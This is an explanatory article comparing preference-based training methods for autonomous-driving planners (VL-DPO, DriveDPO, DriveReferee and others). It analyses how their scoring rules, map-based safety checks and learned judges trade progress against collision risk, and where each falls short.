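According to Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, imitation training followed by training on Gemini's preference pairs raised the pretrained model's RFS by 11.94% and cut its ADE by 10.01%. The paper gives two baseline values for ADE. The 10.01% reduction uses 3.195 metres, but with the 3.112 metres in the table, the reduction is 7.6%.

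Most of the improvement came from imitating the raters' favourite trajectory, which raised RFS by 0.55. Adding Gemini's pairs raised it by another 0.32. Without imitation, Gemini's pairs raised RFS by only 0.15 and moved the plans 68 centimetres further from the raters' favourite. Waymo has published no ratings for the dataset's training scenes, so the team presumably used unpublished ones.

### Did Gemini judge better than the raters?

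Gemini's pairs scored 0.15 higher on RFS than the human pairs. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that Gemini's comparisons were more varied and informative, while the human labels were few and could be noisy. But the raters' marks gave only three pairs per scene, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the quality of the judgements from the effect of their number.

The two sets of pairs probably also came from different models. Gemini chose among the driving model's own proposals, so training could correct that model's typical mistakes. Waymo's raters marked trajectories proposed by a separate prediction model. In a fairer test, raters would pick the best of the same 12 trajectories, and the driving model would be trained on the resulting 11 pairs.

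Human pairs also gave a lower ADE, by 21 centimetres. Both measures are based on the raters' judgement, so neither can show that Gemini's is better. If Gemini detected a danger that the raters had missed, following its judgement could lower the score.

The trajectories Gemini chose had an average RFS of 7.297, compared with 7.228 for those the driving model ranked most likely and 7.084 for a random choice among the 12. The paper does not report how often Gemini chose the trajectory that the raters would have chosen. Gemini's choices were 7.8% closer to the raters' favourite than the driving model's top-ranked trajectories were, and the paper notes that RFS gives no extra credit for a closer match once a plan is within the tolerance around a rated trajectory. Even so, a gain of 0.07 is weak evidence that Gemini's selection is "a high-quality proxy for human preference".

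How often VLMs agree with people varies widely with the material they judge. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a VLM comparing drives in a racing game agreed with experienced players 74% of the time, while the players agreed with each other 79% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1, without special training, matched the labels on NVIDIA's cleaned pairs of driving plans only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though newer models may do better.

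An example in *VL-DPO* shows why a higher RFS does not necessarily mean safer driving. When a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing, the final model drives on more readily than the earlier versions. The paper presents this as better understanding of the scene. That may be right, but a single scene cannot show how often a second pedestrian follows the first.

### DriveDPO: likeness and safety in one score

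No person or AI model compares trajectories in *DriveDPO*. Shang and colleagues start with 8,192 typical trajectories, which they found by grouping recorded human driving. In each scene they give every trajectory a target probability that depends on its rule-based driving score (PDMS) and its distance from the path the human drove. With their published weights, the formula simplifies to:

target probability ∝ PDMS × exp(−0.1 × distance)

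A trajectory with a PDMS of zero gets a target of zero, however closely it matches the human's. But closeness to the human's path can outweigh a fault that lowers the PDMS without making it zero. Suppose one plan stays within 35 centimetres of the human's path at all eight points but fails the time-to-collision check. With full marks for comfort and 80% for progress, its PDMS is 0.5. A second plan has a perfect PDMS of 1 but is 4.2 metres from the human's path at each point. Leaving heading aside, their overall distances from the human's path are about 1 and 12, so the first plan gets a target of 0.45 and the second 0.30, and the model learns to favour the plan that fails the check.

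The DPO stage then corrects the model's own proposals. It samples 1,024 trajectories per scene and uses the one with the highest combined score as the preferred example and the most human-like unsafe trajectory (PDMS below 0.3) as the rejected one.

The threshold of 0.3 mostly catches collisions and departures from the road. A plan that passes the checks for collision, drivable area and time to collision scores at least 5/12, or about 0.42. The plan in the example above fails the time-to-collision check but still scores 0.5, so it would not count as a rejected trajectory either. The model would therefore learn little from DPO about near-misses at normal speed.

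The DPO stage brought the overall score (PDMS) to 90.0. It also raised the share of scenes that passed the time-to-collision check from 93.6% to 94.8%, and the drivable-area result from 97.3 to 98.1. When Shang and colleagues instead used the unsafe trajectory closest to the preferred one as the rejected example, PDMS reached 89.7, so the exact choice of hard example made little difference.

The model trained only on the rules caused more collisions than the imitation-only model. It also made more progress (85.9 against 77.5) and passed the time-to-collision check less often (88.7% against 92.9%). In *Bench2Drive*, a closed-loop test with 220 routes, the full method completed 30.62% of routes successfully, about one route more than the best earlier method in the comparison (30.00%).

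### When good progress can pay for a likely collision

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels single trajectories as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs. It uses only the quarter of candidates closest to the human's path. This kind of training raised the planner's PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6.

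Their planner adds the logarithms of its predicted scores, so that good progress cannot make up for a collision score near zero. It can still make up for a doubtful one. Suppose two plans differ only in their predicted collision score and in their average for progress, time to collision and comfort. The first gets 1.0 and 0.6, the second 0.5 and 0.9. With the published weights, the totals are:

- first plan: 0.5 × ln 1.0 + ln 0.6 = −0.51
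- second plan: 0.5 × ln 0.5 + ln 0.9 = −0.45

The planner picks the second plan, although its own network gives that plan only half marks for avoiding a collision.

A strict order of priorities prevents such trades. In *LexiSafe* (2026), a simulated car trained with a small penalty for crashes often exceeded its crash limit to collect more reward. The paper's own method first brings crashes below the limit, then reduces speeding, and only then increases the reward. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot's choice among candidate movements, so a candidate that fails on a higher priority cannot make up for it by doing well on lower ones. However, it judges candidates relative to the best one available, so the robot still gets a dangerous movement if every candidate is dangerous.

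### DriveReferee: calculating safety from a map

Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, argue that a network does not need to learn whether a car hits something, because a program can calculate it from a map of the scene. Their driving model generates a short video of the future together with a trajectory. A separate program, the referee, then checks the trajectory:

1. It simulates how the car would follow the trajectory.
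2. At each simulated moment, it checks the car's centre and four corners on a grid of 40-centimetre cells. A point outside the drivable area or inside a cell occupied by another vehicle counts as a violation.
3. It records the number of moments with a violation and the smallest clearance.

During training, the safety check uses an accurate map made from the dataset's annotations. The model proposes five trajectories per scene, and the team keeps scenes in which some pass and some fail. The winner is the passing trajectory with the most clearance, whether or not it resembles the human's. The loser is the failing trajectory closest to the human's path.

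The team needed only 462 such pairs. Choosing the trajectory with the widest clearance as the winner raised EPDMS by 0.92 points, compared with 0.63 for choosing the passing trajectory closest to the human's. Training on the winners alone raised it by 0.56, so the dangerous examples helped, as they had in *DriveDPO*.

While driving, the car has no annotated map, so a network predicts one from the front camera. If the planned trajectory fails a check or comes within 40 centimetres of a hazard, the model generates a second trajectory. The referee replaces the first trajectory if the second has fewer violations, or the same number and at least 40 centimetres more clearance.

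This is weaker than a veto because the car still follows one of the plans even if both leave the road. The published design has no emergency stop for that case.

The complete system scored 92.02 PDMS, compared with 91.08 for the model trained only to imitate. Nearly all of the gain came from the additional training, since the model with that training scored 91.96 without any checks while driving. When Yu and colleagues added the checks to the imitation-only model, the checks repaired serious failures in 53 of 12,146 scenes and caused serious failures in 9 others.

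### What happens when the map is wrong

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the predicted map. The map's distance to the road edge was off by 50 centimetres on average, more than the 40-centimetre alarm threshold. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing both plans on the same map. If the map places the whole kerb half a metre too far left, the two plans may still be ranked correctly, but both could be too close to the kerb.

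The referee misses some violations even when the map is accurate. In scenes that the imitation-trained model had failed, it caught 63% of the departures from the drivable area and 79% of the collisions that NAVSIM's official checks found. The violations it reported were correct 99.5% and 93.1% of the time, respectively. The coarse grid and the five test points explain some of the misses. The map has layers for the road and for vehicles, but the paper describes none for pedestrians or cyclists.

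In May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen if the map lacked a hard road edge around a pole and the perception system classified the object as unlikely to cause damage. A car that relies on such a map can treat the space occupied by a pole as drivable. Waymo recalled 672 cars and updated both the software and the map.

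### Gains that disappear in another city

*DriveDPO* and *DriveReferee* both train on versions of the rules later used to score them, which partly explains their better results. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer repeats such training and uses the same judge to decide whether each new version is better. The study trained a planner on scenes from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, using targets chosen by a learned critic, and tested it separately on scenes from Boston that were kept out of the training process.

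When the critic decided which planner to keep, the process kept a worse one in every run. The Boston test rejected all 15 new versions. The critic's errors were only part of the cause. In control runs that started from a stronger planner, a judge that calculated PDMS perfectly on the training cities would still have kept 8 of 15 new versions, although they did worse in Boston.

The main runs used a reduced training set, so a company with far more data might see fewer such failures. In another experiment, the separate test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 changes for the worse.

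Huang, Wan and colleagues also tested two versions of a published planner on a real road. The version with extra reinforcement learning, which had also done better in simulation, drove further into a curve in all six paired trials. Neither version finished the curve before the safety driver stepped in or the run ended early for another reason.

### Which rules need exceptions

The best argument for fixed checks is that measuring distances does not require subjective judgement. Yu and colleagues gave a learned judge 66,385 labelled examples and the same predicted map that the referee used, and it did no better than the referee. In a similar result from Sun and colleagues, a fine-tuned VLM that scored driving directly reached an AUC of 68.7%, compared with 78.0% for DriveJudge, which uses ordinary software for the measurements.

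However, NVIDIA's annotators accepted about 85% of the human driving that had scored badly against fixed rules. One example of such driving is crossing a line to pass a stopped truck, whereas a car that was never allowed to break a rule would wait behind the truck indefinitely.

Excusing exceptions too broadly causes a different problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, studied training labels for GTRS-Dense, a planner that learns to score 16,384 candidate trajectories. The label generator applies NAVSIM's human filter, so if the human driver failed a check, every candidate counts as passing it. For example, if a driver failed the lane-keeping check by moving 70 centimetres aside for a truck, a candidate that swerved three metres for no reason would pass. The filter removed useful distinctions in 10.9% of 103,288 training scenes.

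The exceptions were unevenly spread across the rules:

| Check that the human failed | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 |
| Driving direction | 876 |
| Time to collision | 18 |
| Collision | 10 |
| Drivable area | 0 |

This supports treating lane keeping as a flexible rule and collision avoidance as a fixed one, but the table exaggerates the contrast. NAVSIM's developers had screened the training scenes by scoring the human driver on collisions and staying within the drivable area, but not on lane keeping or traffic lights. They would probably have removed a scene in which the driver left the road to avoid a crash.

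The traffic-light figure also combines two kinds of scene. In about half, every candidate had failed, which suggests that the check or its data was wrong. In the rest, at least one candidate had obeyed the light, but the generator gave the same passing label to the candidates that ran it.

Guo and colleagues continued training the planner with the original labels restored. Lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points in test scenes where the human had broken a rule, but successive plans became less consistent, and there was no clear difference in overall EPDMS. A developer could also leave the disputed check out of training for such scenes, so that the model isn't trained to treat every candidate as passing or the driver as wrong.

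### Decisions that remain with people

| Design | What people supply | What software decides |
|---|---|---|
| VL-DPO | Marks for trajectories, and the prompt | Which of 12 trajectories is best |
| DriveDPO | Recorded driving, the rules and their weights | Which trajectory wins and which loses |
| DriveReferee | Recorded driving, map annotations, the two checks and the alarm distance | Which trajectories pass, and which has the most clearance |

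In *DriveDPO* and *DriveReferee*, engineers make the main value judgements when they choose the rules, and nobody has to compare two clips. These judgements include counting progress as much as time to collision in PDMS and triggering an alarm at 40 centimetres of clearance. They affect every scene, whereas a rater's mistake usually affects one.

In the parked-van example, *DriveDPO*'s rules score the faster pass higher for its progress whenever nobody steps out in the recording. *DriveReferee* measures the distance to the van, which is the same at any speed, and its map cannot show a pedestrian hidden from the camera. Gemini might list the van as a hazard and choose the slower plan, but raters using Waymo's scheme might mark that plan down.

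People could write a fixed rule for this case. If a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within 10 metres from about 32 km/h. If a pedestrian could emerge 10 metres ahead, the rule could limit the car to that speed wherever a vehicle hides the pavement. The rule's designers would still have to decide whether the limit applies beside every parked car on a residential street.
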